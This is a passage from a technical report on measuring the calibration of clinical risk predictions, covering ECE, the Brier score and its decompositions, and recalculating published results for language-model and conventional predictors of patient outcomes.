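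The usual confidence interval is a poor substitute for this check. Researchers normally calculate it by bootstrapping (resampling the patients many times), but resampling adds noise and pushes the values up again. For the recalibrated ADNEX model, the interval for ECE ran from 0.019 to 0.050, excluding the estimate itself, 0.017. Such an interval almost never includes 0, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying their correction to each resample, which allows an interval to reach 0, but they have not yet tested how often these intervals contain the true value.

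A paper that reports ECE should state which version it used, how it formed the groups, and the number of patients and events. It should also give the prevalence, the O:E ratio to show the direction of the average error, and a reliability diagram with confidence intervals. For Model B, the paper would report an ECE for predicted risk of 0.256 with three groups (0.016 expected by chance), an O:E ratio of 0.22, and 74 events among 1,000 patients.

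## The Brier score, its decomposition, and a recalculation of published results

The null model, which gives every patient the same risk, has an ECE of 0. The Brier score penalises that failure to separate patients as well as wrong risk values. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum over patients of (predicted risk − outcome)²

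Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% adds 0.64 to the sum if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. In Model A's middle group, the 20 patients with the event add 0.81 each and the 180 without it add 0.01 each, for a total of 18. The low group adds 13.72 and the high group 24, so the Brier score is 55.72 / 1,000, or 0.0557. Model B, with its inflated risks, scores 0.1354, which is worse than the 0.0685 for the null model, which gives every patient a risk of 7.4%.

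### Why the true risk gets the best expected score

Suppose a patient's true risk is q and a model predicts p. The event happens with probability q and costs (1 − p)². Otherwise the cost is p². The expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the prediction, and the first is 0 only when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that any prediction other than the true risk has a worse expected score. For a patient with a true risk of 40%, the expected score is 0.24 for a prediction of 40% and 0.49 for a prediction of 90%.

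Squaring the difference is essential because, if the score averaged absolute differences instead, the best score would come from predicting 0% for every patient whose risk is below 50%. For example, if a patient has a 10% risk and the model predicts p, the expected absolute difference is 0.1 + 0.8p, which is lowest when p is 0.

The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, which may not match a doctor's priorities. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the example of a patient with a 10% risk. A prediction of 0% has an expected score of 0.1000, and a prediction of 25% has a worse one, 0.1125. Many doctors would prefer 25%, because 0% rules the event out. The penalty also depends only on the absolute size of the error. Predicting 10 percentage points too high adds 0.01 to the expected score whether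 the true risk is 40% or 1%, although in the second case the prediction is 11 times the true risk.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 A. H. Murphy, writing in a meteorology journal, showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra line by line. Put all patients with the same predicted risk p into one group, and let q be the group's event rate. By the same algebra as for a single patient, the group's average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Let w be the group's share of all patients and ȳ the prevalence. Averaging over the groups gives:

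Brier score = sum of w(p − q)² + sum of w × q(1 − q)

The second sum equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the variance of the event rates across groups, which gives Murphy's formula:

Brier score = sum of w(p − q)² − sum of w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term, *reliability*, is the average squared calibration error, so a lower value is better despite the name. The second term, *resolution*, measures how far the groups' event rates lie from the prevalence. The formula subtracts it because a higher value is better. The third term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the prevalence, so it is the same for every model tested on the same patients.

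In the 1,000-patient example, uncertainty is 0.074 × 0.926 = 0.0685. Resolution is 0.7 × 0.054² + 0.2 × 0.026² + 0.1 × 0.326² = 0.0128. Model B's reliability is 0.7 × 0.18² + 0.2 × 0.40² + 0.1 × 0.50² = 0.0797.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0128 | 0.0685 | 0.0557 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.0797 | 0.0128 | 0.0685 | 0.1354 | −0.98 |
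| C | 0.0039 | 0.0128 | 0.0685 | 0.0596 | 0.13 |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0.0685 | 0.0685 | 0 |

Models A, B and C have the same resolution because they sort patients into the same three groups. Recalibration can remove the whole reliability term but cannot add resolution. To add resolution, a model has to separate patients to whom it currently assigns the same risk, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) explain in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*. In the earlier example of men and women in Model A's middle group, predicting 4% for the men and 16% for the women, instead of 10% for both, would lower the Brier score from 0.0557 to 0.0550, entirely through higher resolution.

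An error in the average predicted risk can account for much of a large reliability term. Model B's mean predicted risk is 25.6 percentage points too high, and the square of that error, 0.0655, makes up about four-fifths of its reliability term. The model that Lee and colleagues tested predicted a mean risk of death of 31% when 2.6% of patients died. Its reliability term is therefore at least the square of that difference, about 0.08. Resolution can at most cancel the uncertainty term, so the model's Brier score for this task must also be at least 0.08, more than three times the null model's 0.025.

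A Brier score alone does not show how much each component contributes to it. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) points out that two clinical prediction rules tested on the same patients can have similar scores for different reasons, which need different corrections. It proposes a method that splits the difference between two scores into parts for average error, the spread of the predictions, and how the errors line up with the predicted risks.

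### The null model and the scaled Brier score

The null model's reliability and resolution terms are zero, so its Brier score is ȳ(1 − ȳ). This is 0.25 when half of the patients have the event and 0.0099 when 1% do. The December 2024 preprint by Van Calster and colleagues misprints the second figure as 0.09, which is the score at a prevalence of 10%. Judged against the misprint, a score of 0.03 for a 1% event would seem three times better than the null model's, when it is three times worse.

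The *scaled Brier score*, also called the Brier skill score, makes the comparison explicit:

Scaled Brier score = 1 − (model's Brier score / null model's Brier score)

The scaled Brier score is 1 for a model that predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty, 0 for the null model and negative for anything worse. For rare events, it can also show a difference that disappears when Brier scores are rounded. *ITU-DESC* (2026) describes a dementia risk score tested on the UK Biobank cohort. The model and the null model both had a Brier score of 0.010 for the rarer of the two outcomes, which had a mean predicted risk of about 1%. The scaled score was 0.035 (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.043), so the model was slightly but clearly better than the null model.

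A model with such low values is not necessarily poor. Hoessly proves that even the true risks cannot score much better than the null model if patients' risks are all similar. The true risks can also score worse than the null model by chance. This happened in 6% of samples in one of his simulations, where each sample had 300 patients and true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 20%.

Raw Brier scores from different groups of patients are not comparable. Hoessly simulated one set of patients from a model of osteoporosis, which 7% of people had, and another from a model of smoking, with a rate of 26%. Perfect predictions of smoking had a median score of 0.168. Osteoporosis predictions that were 10 percentage points too high for everyone scored 0.064, which looks far better, even though the average prediction was more than twice the true rate. Perfect osteoporosis predictions scored 0.054.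 The difference of 0.010 is easy to overlook, and in samples of 300 patients the scores for perfect predictions ranged from 0.037 to 0.074.

Equal prevalence doesn't make Brier scores comparable across populations. Perfect predictions scored 0.200 where true risks clustered around 50%, which is worse than the 0.179 scored by predictions with random errors of up to 20 points where true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

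Readers also need to know which formula a paper used. *Calibration in Context* (2026) defines the Brier score for outcomes with several classes by adding the squared errors for every class. For a yes-or-no outcome, this counts each error twice, once for "event" and once for "no event", which doubles both the model's score and the null model's.

If a model scores worse than the null model, its published Brier score and the event rate are enough to calculate a minimum calibration error. Resolution is never negative, so the model's reliability term is at least as large as the difference between the two scores. For Model B the difference is 0.1354 − 0.0685 = 0.0669. The square root is 0.26, so the model's predicted risks are off by at least 26 percentage points in the root-mean-square sense, an average that gives large errors extra weight. The true figure is 28 points.

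### CORP: a decomposition without arbitrary groups

Murphy's formula is exact only when all patients in a group have the same predicted risk. Most models give nearly every patient a different risk, so researchers have to group patients whose risks differ, and the three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. For example, merging Model C's middle and high groups cuts its reliability term from 0.0039 to 0.0005. The terms then add up to 0.0622, but the Brier score is still 0.0596.

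Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, found the same instability in reliability diagrams. For forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, on 86 days, the diagram changed drastically depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 groups. Their alternative, CORP, uses isotonic regression to determine the groups from the data.

An algorithm called pool-adjacent-violators does the work. It sorts patients by predicted risk and starts with one group for each distinct value. Wherever a group has a lower event rate than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until the rates never fall. Suppose a language model writes four different risks:

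| Risk written by the model | Patients | Events | Observed rate | Rate after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 15 | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 100 | 8 | 8% | 7% |
| 20% | 100 | 6 | 6% | 7% |
| 30% | 100 | 25 | 25% | 25% |

The observed rate falls from 8% to 6% between the two middle groups, so they become one group with 14 events among 200 patients. The last column is each patient's recalibrated risk.

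CORP then compares three Brier scores: those of the model, the recalibrated risks and the null model. *Miscalibration* is the model's score minus the recalibrated score. *Discrimination* is the null score minus the recalibrated score. *Uncertainty* is the null score. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty equals the model's score exactly, and miscalibration and discrimination can't be negative. If the observed rates already rise with the predicted risks, as in Models A, B and C, the results match those of Murphy's decomposition.

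The rain forecasts show why the decomposition is useful. The null score was 0.244. A leading physical weather model scored 0.266, the worst of four methods, while a statistically corrected version of it scored 0.232. The original model had better discrimination (0.044 against 0.030), and its poor total score came from its miscalibration of 0.066. With good recalibration, it would have scored better than the corrected version.

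In small samples, CORP tends to overestimate both miscalibration and discrimination. It fits the recalibrated risks to the same outcomes that it then uses to score them, so they look better than they would on new patients. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), a study of language models rather than patients, uses CORP only descriptively for this reason and compares its terms only within one dataset. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the recalibration on separate data.

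### GPT models in the emergency department

Medical papers often present the Brier score as a measure of calibration. For example, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025), which compares GPT models with conventional ones on data from Vanderbilt and MIMIC-IV, describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as the worst possible. Its results show why this interpretation is wrong.

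The researchers drew 1,500 random records from each hospital's data and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each patient's details as structured text. They asked the models for a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct. In the MIMIC-IV task, the models used details including age, race, vital signs on arrival at the emergency department and recent hospital visits to predict transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Another version of the prompt added five example patients with their outcomes, usually chosen because they resembled the patient. The conventional model was a set of boosted decision trees, which the researchers trained and tested by ten-fold cross-validation.

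| Model, MIMIC-IV emergency task | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Boosted trees | 0.894 | 0.042 |

GPT-3.5 ranked patients hardly better than chance, yet its Brier score was much closer to the trees' than to GPT-4's because the event was rare. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) used an emergency-department dataset with the same number of records, 393,576, and reported that about 93.5% of patients did not have the event. It also counted deaths as events, so the event rate in the earlier study was probably a little lower. At an event rate of 6.5%, the null model would score about 0.061, which is almost exactly GPT-3.5's score.

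A model that predicted about 6% for everyone would therefore get about the same score as GPT-3.5. A model that predicted 0% for everyone would score 0.065, almost as good, and would miss every patient who needed intensive care. The Brier score barely distinguishes these two constant predictions, but an O:E ratio would clearly separate them. The paper's calibration curves show that GPT-3.5 is badly miscalibrated.

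GPT-4's Brier score exceeds the null model's by about 0.158, which implies a root-mean-square calibration error of at least 40 percentage points. The true event rate among the 1,500 sampled patients could have differed somewhat from 6.5%, but this would change the estimate by only one or two percentage points.

The trees' Brier score is about 0.019 better than the null model's, so their resolution is at least 0.019, which is enough to account for their whole lead over GPT-3.5. Their calibration curve lay almost on the diagonal, which is the evidence that they were well calibrated. The Brier score could not have established this.

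Adding examples to the prompt affected AUROC and the Brier score differently. GPT-3.5 ranked patients better with examples but had a worse Brier score. GPT-4's AUROC hardly changed, while its Brier score fell by 0.067, so the examples mainly improved its calibration. Its Brier score was still two and a half times that of the null model.

In the Vanderbilt task of predicting discharge within 24 hours, GPT-3.5 had a Brier score of 0.384. This is worse than the null model at any event rate, because the null model never scores above 0.25. GPT-4 scored 0.251, about the same as predicting 50% for every patient.

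### Recalculating the results for CURA

A method can greatly improve a model's Brier score and still leave the model worse than the null model. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the calibration of risk predictions from clinical notes. They took three language models trained on biomedical or clinical text (BioGPT, BioClinicalBERT and ClinicalBERT) and fine-tuned each one to predict an outcome from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. They then froze each model and used it to convert each note into a vector.

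They trained 32 small classifiers on these lists and averaged their predictions. The baseline uses a standard training objective with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which tends to inflate predicted risks. CURA adds two terms to that objective. The first penalises confident mistakes. The second pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the event rate among the 100 or 200 training patients with the most similar notes, and pulls harder where those patients' outcomes are mixed.

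Wang and colleagues tested predictions of five outcomes with five-fold cross-validation, using about 323,000 hospital stays to predict death after discharge and 142,000 for the other four outcomes. Their results tables do not include the null model. The null scores below were calculated for this report as ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the event rate given in the paper's appendix.

| Outcome and language model | Event rate | Null score (calculated) | Baseline | CURA |
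|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge, BioGPT | 0.88% | 0.0087 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge, BioGPT | 2.87% | 0.0279 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| Death in hospital, BioGPT | 1.71% | 0.0168 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Intensive care for over a day, BioGPT | 2.50% | 0.0244 | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Discharge within 12 hours, BioGPT | 0.74% | 0.0073 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Death in hospital, ClinicalBERT | 1.71% | 0.0168 | 0.169 | 0.150 |

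CURA improved the Brier score in every row of the table and in the nine combinations of outcome and model that the table leaves out. For death within 7 days, the score more than halved, while AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.892. Better ranking cannot explain the whole 0.017 drop in the score, because resolution can never exceed the uncertainty term, which is 0.0087 here. About half of the improvement or more must therefore come from better calibration. For ClinicalBERT, AUROC stayed at about 0.685 while the Brier score fell by 0.019, which also points to calibration.

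Even after CURA, all 15 combinations scored worse than the null model. Fewer than 1 patient in 100 died within 7 days, yet for this outcome the excess over the null score implies a root-mean-square calibration error of at least 15 percentage points for the baseline and 8 for CURA. For death in hospital with ClinicalBERT, CURA lowers the minimum error only from 39 points to 36. Wang and colleagues also tried putting more weight on the term that penalises confident mistakes, which lowered the 7-day score to 0.012, still above the null model's 0.0087.

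Small errors in the event rate would not change this conclusion, because the rate would have to be about 1.5% for the null model to score as badly as CURA did on 7-day death. The two-class version of the Brier score, which is twice as large, does not explain the result either, because the null model also does better on the negative log-likelihood, which has no doubled version. The paper reports this measure, the average of −log(probability the model gave to what happened), which is also strictly proper. The null model would score 0.050 for 7-day death, compared with 0.120 for the baseline and 0.075 for CURA. BioGPT with CURA is also worse than the null model on this measure for the other four outcomes.

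CURA's predictions could still help a hospital choose which discharged patients to telephone first. But for estimating an individual patient's risk, giving every patient the same 0.9% estimate would produce a better Brier score than CURA's predictions would.

The recalculation gives only the error's minimum size. Finding out whether the risks are too high or too low, and for which patients, would require the patient-level predictions. Raising every patient's risk by 8 points adds 0.0064 to the Brier score, and so does raising the risk of 1 patient in 100 by 80 points, which leaves the other 99% of predictions unchanged. The extra weight on rare outcomes suggests that the risks are too high, but this can't be confirmed from the published averages. The paper also reports a fall in the share of patients who died after the model had confidently rated them low-risk, but this does not settle the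 question, because inflating everyone's risk would also reduce that share.

The published figures are also not enough to determine whether CURA beats simple recalibration. Perfectly recalibrated risks never have a worse expected Brier score than the null model, so a good recalibration of the baseline should bring its 7-day score to about 0.0087 or lower, well below CURA's 0.015. About 2,800 patients in the data died within 7 days, which is plenty to fit such a correction. Testing this would require each patient's predicted risk and outcome.

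## Retrospective tests of language models against patient outcomes

The published averages for CURA give only a lower bound on its calibration error. Researchers who hold the patient records can measure the error itself with a retrospective test. They give the model only the information available about past patients at some earlier moment, then compare its predictions with the recorded outcomes. Few such tests of language models cover both discrimination and calibration, and most of those found that the models ranked patients usably well but overestimated their risk.

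### Five outcomes from one hospital's records

MedJev is the best-documented case, with an average predicted risk of death of 31% when 2.6% of patients died. Lee and colleagues tested it on MIMIC-IV patients for five yes-or-no outcomes. To predict death or a stay of more than seven days, they gave it a summary of the patient's previous year, up to 24 hours after admission. They asked it at discharge whether the patient would be readmitted, and at two points early in an emergency department visit whether the patient would be admitted.

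For comparison, they gave the same prompts to Qwen3.5-9B, the general-purpose language model that MedJev is built on. They also trained XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, on up to 1,000 patients with known outcomes. Each cell gives AUROC and then ECE, except in the recalibration column, which gives only ECE because recalibration does not change AUROC.

| Outcome | Event rate | MedJev | MedJev's ECE after recalibration | Qwen3.5-9B | XGBoost |
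|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 / 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.899 / 0.43 | 0.902 / 0.01 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 / 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.650 / 0.37 | 0.684 / 0.05 |
| Stay over 7 days | 22.9% | 0.688 / 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.664 / 0.35 | 0.719 / 0.06 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 37.9% | 0.745 / 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.756 / 0.22 | 0.809 / 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 44.9% | 0.742 / 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.769 / 0.14 | 0.824 / 0.04 |

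MedJev and XGBoost ranked patients about equally well by risk of death in hospital, but MedJev's ECE was 0.286 and XGBoost's was 0.014. MedJev's ECE equals the amount by which its mean predicted risk exceeded the death rate, so its predictions were too high at every risk level.

For both language models, the error shrank as the event rate approached 50%. The prompts contained no information about how common each outcome was, and the models' answer probabilities were too high for rare outcomes. XGBoost, by contrast, learned the event rate from its training patients. MedJev's extra training to output probabilities gave it a lower ECE than Qwen3.5-9B on all five outcomes, but more than half of the error remained.

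Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller model in the same test, had an AUROC of 0.711 and an ECE of 0.02 for death in hospital. This ECE is far lower than MedJev's, but it is weak evidence of good risk estimates because a model that predicted 0% for everyone would have an ECE of 0.026 at this death rate. On readmission, which is more common, Qwen3.5-2B had an ECE of 0.19 and ranked patients no better than chance.

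### How many patients the correction needs

Lee and colleagues corrected MedJev's risks with Platt scaling, a logistic regression with two fitted numbers. According to their abstract, 50–200 patients with known outcomes were enough to reduce the ECE from 0.286 to 0.007. In their experiment on sample size, however, the ECE for death with 50 patients was about 0.03, again no better than predicting 0% for everyone. With 200 patients, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the five outcomes, so the 0.007 probably came from a larger sample.

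The difficulty arises because deaths are rare. About 2.2% of admissions in the dataset ended in death, so a random sample of 50 contains about one death on average, and about a third of such samples contain none. A hospital that wanted to correct predicted risks of death this way should base its sample size on the number of deaths rather than the number of patients.

The test set also limits precision. The 95% confidence interval for MedJev's AUROC on death runs from 0.881 to 0.960. The full held-out set contains more than 700 deaths and would give an interval about a third as wide, so Lee and colleagues seem to have scored only a sample with fewer than 100 deaths. The difference between 0.007 for the corrected MedJev and 0.014 for XGBoost is too small to rank the two models.

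The researchers fitted a separate correction for each outcome and did not test whether one would work for another. A rough calculation suggests it would not. On average, MedJev's predicted odds of death were about 17 times too high. If it also consistently overestimated readmission, its average predicted readmission risk was about 48%, with odds about 3.5 times too high. The death correction would reduce that 48% to about 5%, but 20.5% of patients were readmitted.

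A temperature fitted on exam questions to correct answer confidence raised ECE from 0.071 to 0.112 when applied to DiagnosisArena, a set of published case reports, and barely changed it on another set of cases.

### A diabetes model with the right spread and the wrong level

Training a language model on patient outcomes does not always make its average predicted risk match the observed rate. *DIASENTINEL* describes a version of Qwen2.5-14B that researchers fine-tuned on records from Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. They used the probabilities of the model's answer tokens to estimate the risk of type 2 diabetes within a year. The model's AUROC was 0.737 (95% confidence interval 0.694 to 0.773), but its uncorrected risks averaged 21.3%, compared with an observed rate of 6.0%.

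The fitted correction had a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of −1.57, so the model's odds were about 4.8 times too high for every patient, but the spread of the risks was right. The paper calls the uncorrected risks overconfident, which normally means too extreme, but a slope of 1 is evidence against that. Adding extra cases to the training data produces this kind of uniform shift, and training data in which about 24% of patients developed diabetes would have been enough to produce a shift of this size.

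After correction, the risks matched outcomes closely in each of the system's three tiers:

| Tier | Patients | Mean predicted risk | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (5.6% or more) | 1,619 | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| Medium (3.5% to 5.6%) | 1,184 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Low (below 3.5%) | 2,179 | 2.4% | 2.2% |

This check covers all 4,982 held-out patients, probably including those the researchers used to fit the correction. Such overlap would make the result look slightly too good, but a correction with two fitted parameters cannot overfit much with about 300 cases.

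The tier names are a separate problem. The high-risk tier includes a third of all patients and starts at 5.6%, below the average risk of 6.0%. A doctor who saw only the words "high risk" would get the wrong impression of patients in that tier who are less likely than average to develop diabetes, even though the risk estimates are well calibrated.

The researchers applied the same correction method to two conventional models and compared them with the language model on 2,491 patients. The Brier score was 0.054 for the language model, 0.053 for XGBoost and 0.057 for logistic regression. The null model would score about 0.056. The language model therefore gave good average risks but little information about which patients would develop diabetes, and the conventional models were not much better.

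### Models prompted without training on outcomes

*Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models*, presented by Markus and Seinen at the 2025 symposium of OHDSI (an international network for research on health records), compares a prompted language model with a conventional model on Dutch general-practice records. The researchers gave Qwen3-30B-A3B each patient's age, sex and a list of conditions and drugs, and asked for a probability to two decimal places. The conventional model was LASSO, a logistic regression that discards weak predictors, trained on the same information from three-quarters of the patients. They tested both models on the remaining quarter.

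The language model had an AUROC of 0.742 for predicting dementia within five years, compared with 0.841 for LASSO (30,985 patients, 2.29% of whom developed dementia). For heart failure or stroke in people with type 2 diabetes, its AUROC was 0.684, compared with 0.779 for LASSO (9,109 patients, 6.81% of whom were affected). In calibration plots, predicted and observed risks agreed much better for LASSO. The language model also gave many patients similar values. But Markus and Seinen give no O:E ratio, intercept or slope, so a reader can't tell whether a typical predicted risk was slightly wrong or several times too high.

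Other prompted models had different calibration problems. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested language models on sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia data. The models' uncorrected probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and their Brier scores were very poor. Jang and colleagues found a mean ECE of 0.239 for gpt-oss-120b without training.

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) asked leading models to estimate how long cancer patients would live and tested the estimates with D-Calibration. If a model's survival curves are right, a tenth of patients should die while their predicted survival probability is between 100% and 90%, another tenth while it is between 90% and 80%, and so on. The test rejected good calibration for most combinations of model, cancer type and patient group, and the paper calls those that passed exceptions.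 Like the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, D-Calibration gives a p-value and doesn't measure the size of the error.

### A prompted model with nearly correct risks

The best counterexample comes from intensive care. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, studied patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst artery. Some of these patients later lose blood supply to part of the brain, usually 3 to 14 days after the bleed. The main analysis covered 201 patients from one hospital in Antalya, Türkiye, and this happened to 60 of them (29.9%).

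The researchers gave GPT-5.5 Thinking each patient's data in a new chat and asked for a risk as a whole-number percentage. They did this with data from day 1, then days 1 and 3, then days 1, 3 and 5. Two intensive care specialists, with 14 and 16 years of experience, assessed the same data without knowing the outcomes.

| Data given | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | AUROC, specialists | Calibration intercept (95% interval) | Calibration slope (95% interval) |
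|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | 0.724 and 0.712 | −0.04 (−0.36 to 0.29) | 0.81 (0.44 to 1.18) |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.709 | 0.728 and 0.725 | −0.24 (−0.57 to 0.09) | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.29) |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.747 | 0.764 and 0.738 | −0.35 (−0.68 to −0.02) | 0.97 (0.59 to 1.35) |

On day 1, the average predicted risk almost exactly matched the observed rate. By day 5, the predicted odds were about 1.4 times the true odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 38% had a true risk of about 30%. This error is small compared with MedJev's. The model's Brier scores, 0.183 to 0.189, were 10–13% better than the null model's 0.209.

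But the intervals are wide because there were only 60 events, well below the 100 that statisticians recommend for estimating an intercept and slope. The day-1 data are compatible with a slope of 0.44, which would mean the predicted risks were much too extreme.

The specialists' calibration is hard to compare with the model's because they chose one of four ranges, such as 26–50%, and the researchers replaced each range with its midpoint. When the researchers grouped the model's percentages into the same ranges, its day-1 AUROC fell from 0.703 to 0.666, and they could no longer show that it was about as good as the specialists at that stage.

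One possible reason for the good calibration is that the complication is common. MedJev's errors were also smallest for the most common outcomes. Another is that medical texts describe how often the complication occurs, so a language model may have learned a rate close to the one in Antalya.

GPT-5.5 also gave a separate confidence in each estimate, but this averaged about 74% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong, so it was almost useless for telling the two apart. MedJev had the opposite problem, as its confidence was well calibrated but its patient risks were not.

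*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* reports that prompted GPT and Gemini models predicted whether students would screen positive for depression with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.83 on two test groups of more than 2,000 students each. The calibration slopes were between 0.86 and 1.04, so the spread of the predicted risks was about right, but the intercepts were between −0.71 and −1.21, which means the predicted odds were two to three times too high.

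A logistic regression trained on the students' results did worse, with intercepts of −1.39 and −1.20, while XGBoost slightly underestimated the risk. The outcome was a questionnaire score rather than a diagnosed illness, so the study is weaker evidence about clinical events than the Antalya study.

### When a conventional model makes the prediction

Some developers use a language model only to read notes. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes ClaMPAPP, a system for children with suspected appendicitis. A language model extracts details such as age, white blood cell count and appendix diameter from a written case description, and XGBoost calculates the risk from them. Bateni and Abdolali trained XGBoost on data from 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and tested the system on other children from the same hospital and on children from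 Düsseldorf.

| | Regensburg | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 202 | 301 |
| Had appendicitis | 43% | 76% |
| AUROC | 0.982 | 0.804 |
| Calibration intercept | −2.94 | −0.06 |
| Calibration slope | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| ECE | 0.167 | 0.096 |

The calibration errors differed between the two hospitals. At Regensburg, the ranking was almost perfect, but the predicted odds were nearly 20 times too high. At Düsseldorf, the calibration slope was about half the ideal value, so the predicted risks were much too extreme. The Düsseldorf intercept is close to 0, but the paper does not state which of the two kinds of intercept it is. The two kinds can differ greatly when the slope is this low, so a value near 0 does not prove that the average predicted risk was right.

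Moving a correction from one hospital to the other would have done harm. The Regensburg correction would cut a predicted risk of 90% to below 40% at the other hospital, where 76% of the children had appendicitis. Bateni and Abdolali fitted a new correction at each hospital, which lowered ECE to 0.039 and 0.026. They fitted and scored each correction on the same children, so these figures are optimistic, as they acknowledge.

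ClaMPAPP is evidence that removing the language model from the prediction step does not guarantee calibrated risks. It doesn't show whether language models would have been worse calibrated, because the researchers required yes-or-no answers when they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and other models directly, so there were no probabilities to check.

### Later patients and live use

Tests on later patients are closer to real use than tests on a random selection, and results are often worse. Jiang and colleagues tested NYUTron, which predicts readmission from discharge notes. Its AUROC was 0.841 on notes drawn at random from the training period and 0.802 on notes from a later period. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches notes for side effects of cancer treatment. Over three months of silent use on 884 new notes,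 it performed worse than in retrospective tests. The researchers scored it by F1, because its task was to find side effects already in the notes.

Few prospective studies have published calibration results. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* is a prospective study of fine-tuned models that process images as well as text. The calibration slope was 4.71, which means the predicted risks were far too close together. When the predicted odds of suicidal ideation were 20% higher at one moment than at another, the true odds were about 2.4 times as high. The researchers advise using the output only to rank risk. DIASENTINEL is deployed at its hospital, but its published calibration was measured on held-out records. None of the studies described here reports the calibration of a prompted language model in live clinical use.

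Evidence from other clinical AI suggests that calibration measured before launch may not last. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. The paper does not identify them as language models. Their developers did not change the models or thresholds during the study, but calibration drifted in all four, often before AUROC changed noticeably. The decline was more strongly associated with changes in how staff recorded data, such as more missing or delayed inputs, than with changes in the patients. A hospital that monitored only AUROC could therefore miss early calibration drift.

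### What past records cannot settle

Most of these studies used data from one hospital, and ClaMPAPP used data from two. Having so few hospitals matters more for calibration than for ranking, because event rates, documentation and treatment all differ between hospitals. Prompt wording and language may matter too. Ay and colleagues prompted in Turkish, and Lee and colleagues tried only one prompt per task.

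Researchers can also distort the event rate by choosing which patients to include. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on sudden kidney damage in MIMIC-IV patients, selected so that about half had the condition. When given no examples, the model answered "no" for everyone, with an average confidence of 86%. That implies an average risk of 14%, but about 51% of the 300 test patients had the condition. Because the researchers set that rate themselves, the gap doesn't show how wrong a 14% estimate would be on an ordinary ward.

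The Antalya study left out 13 patients who died or were declared brain-dead before day 5, and 15 more whose outcome the expert panel could not determine. All 15 had died or were brain-dead, so the results apply only to patients who survive the first days.

Retrospective records can contain information that doctors would not have had at the time. ClaMPAPP's inputs include length of stay, which doctors don't know when a child arrives with stomach pain. To guard against this problem, Lee and colleagues removed discharge diagnoses from the data for their 24-hour predictions.

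Ay and colleagues measured the effect by reviewing the records of the 60 patients with the complication, and found that 16 already had documented signs of it by day 5. With these patients removed, the model's AUROC was 0.706 with day-1 data and 0.710 with all three days, so the apparent gain from extra data disappeared. The event rate also fell, from 29.9% to 23.8%. They report no calibration results for this group, but the risks predicted on day 5, already somewhat too high, may be further off for patients whose complication had not yet begun. The model's inputs also included drops in consciousness score, which were part of the definition of the complication.

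**Possible overlap between training and test data.** MedJev was trained on MIMIC-IV notes, which may have helped it predict deaths in the test. Discharge summaries often record whether a patient died, and the paper does not state whether the developers excluded test patients' notes from training. Exposure to those notes probably does not explain the whole result, because Qwen3.5-9B, without this adaptation, already had an AUROC of 0.899 for death. MedJev's risk estimates were also inaccurate despite any such exposure. The Antalya study used private records, so its result is more convincing on this point.

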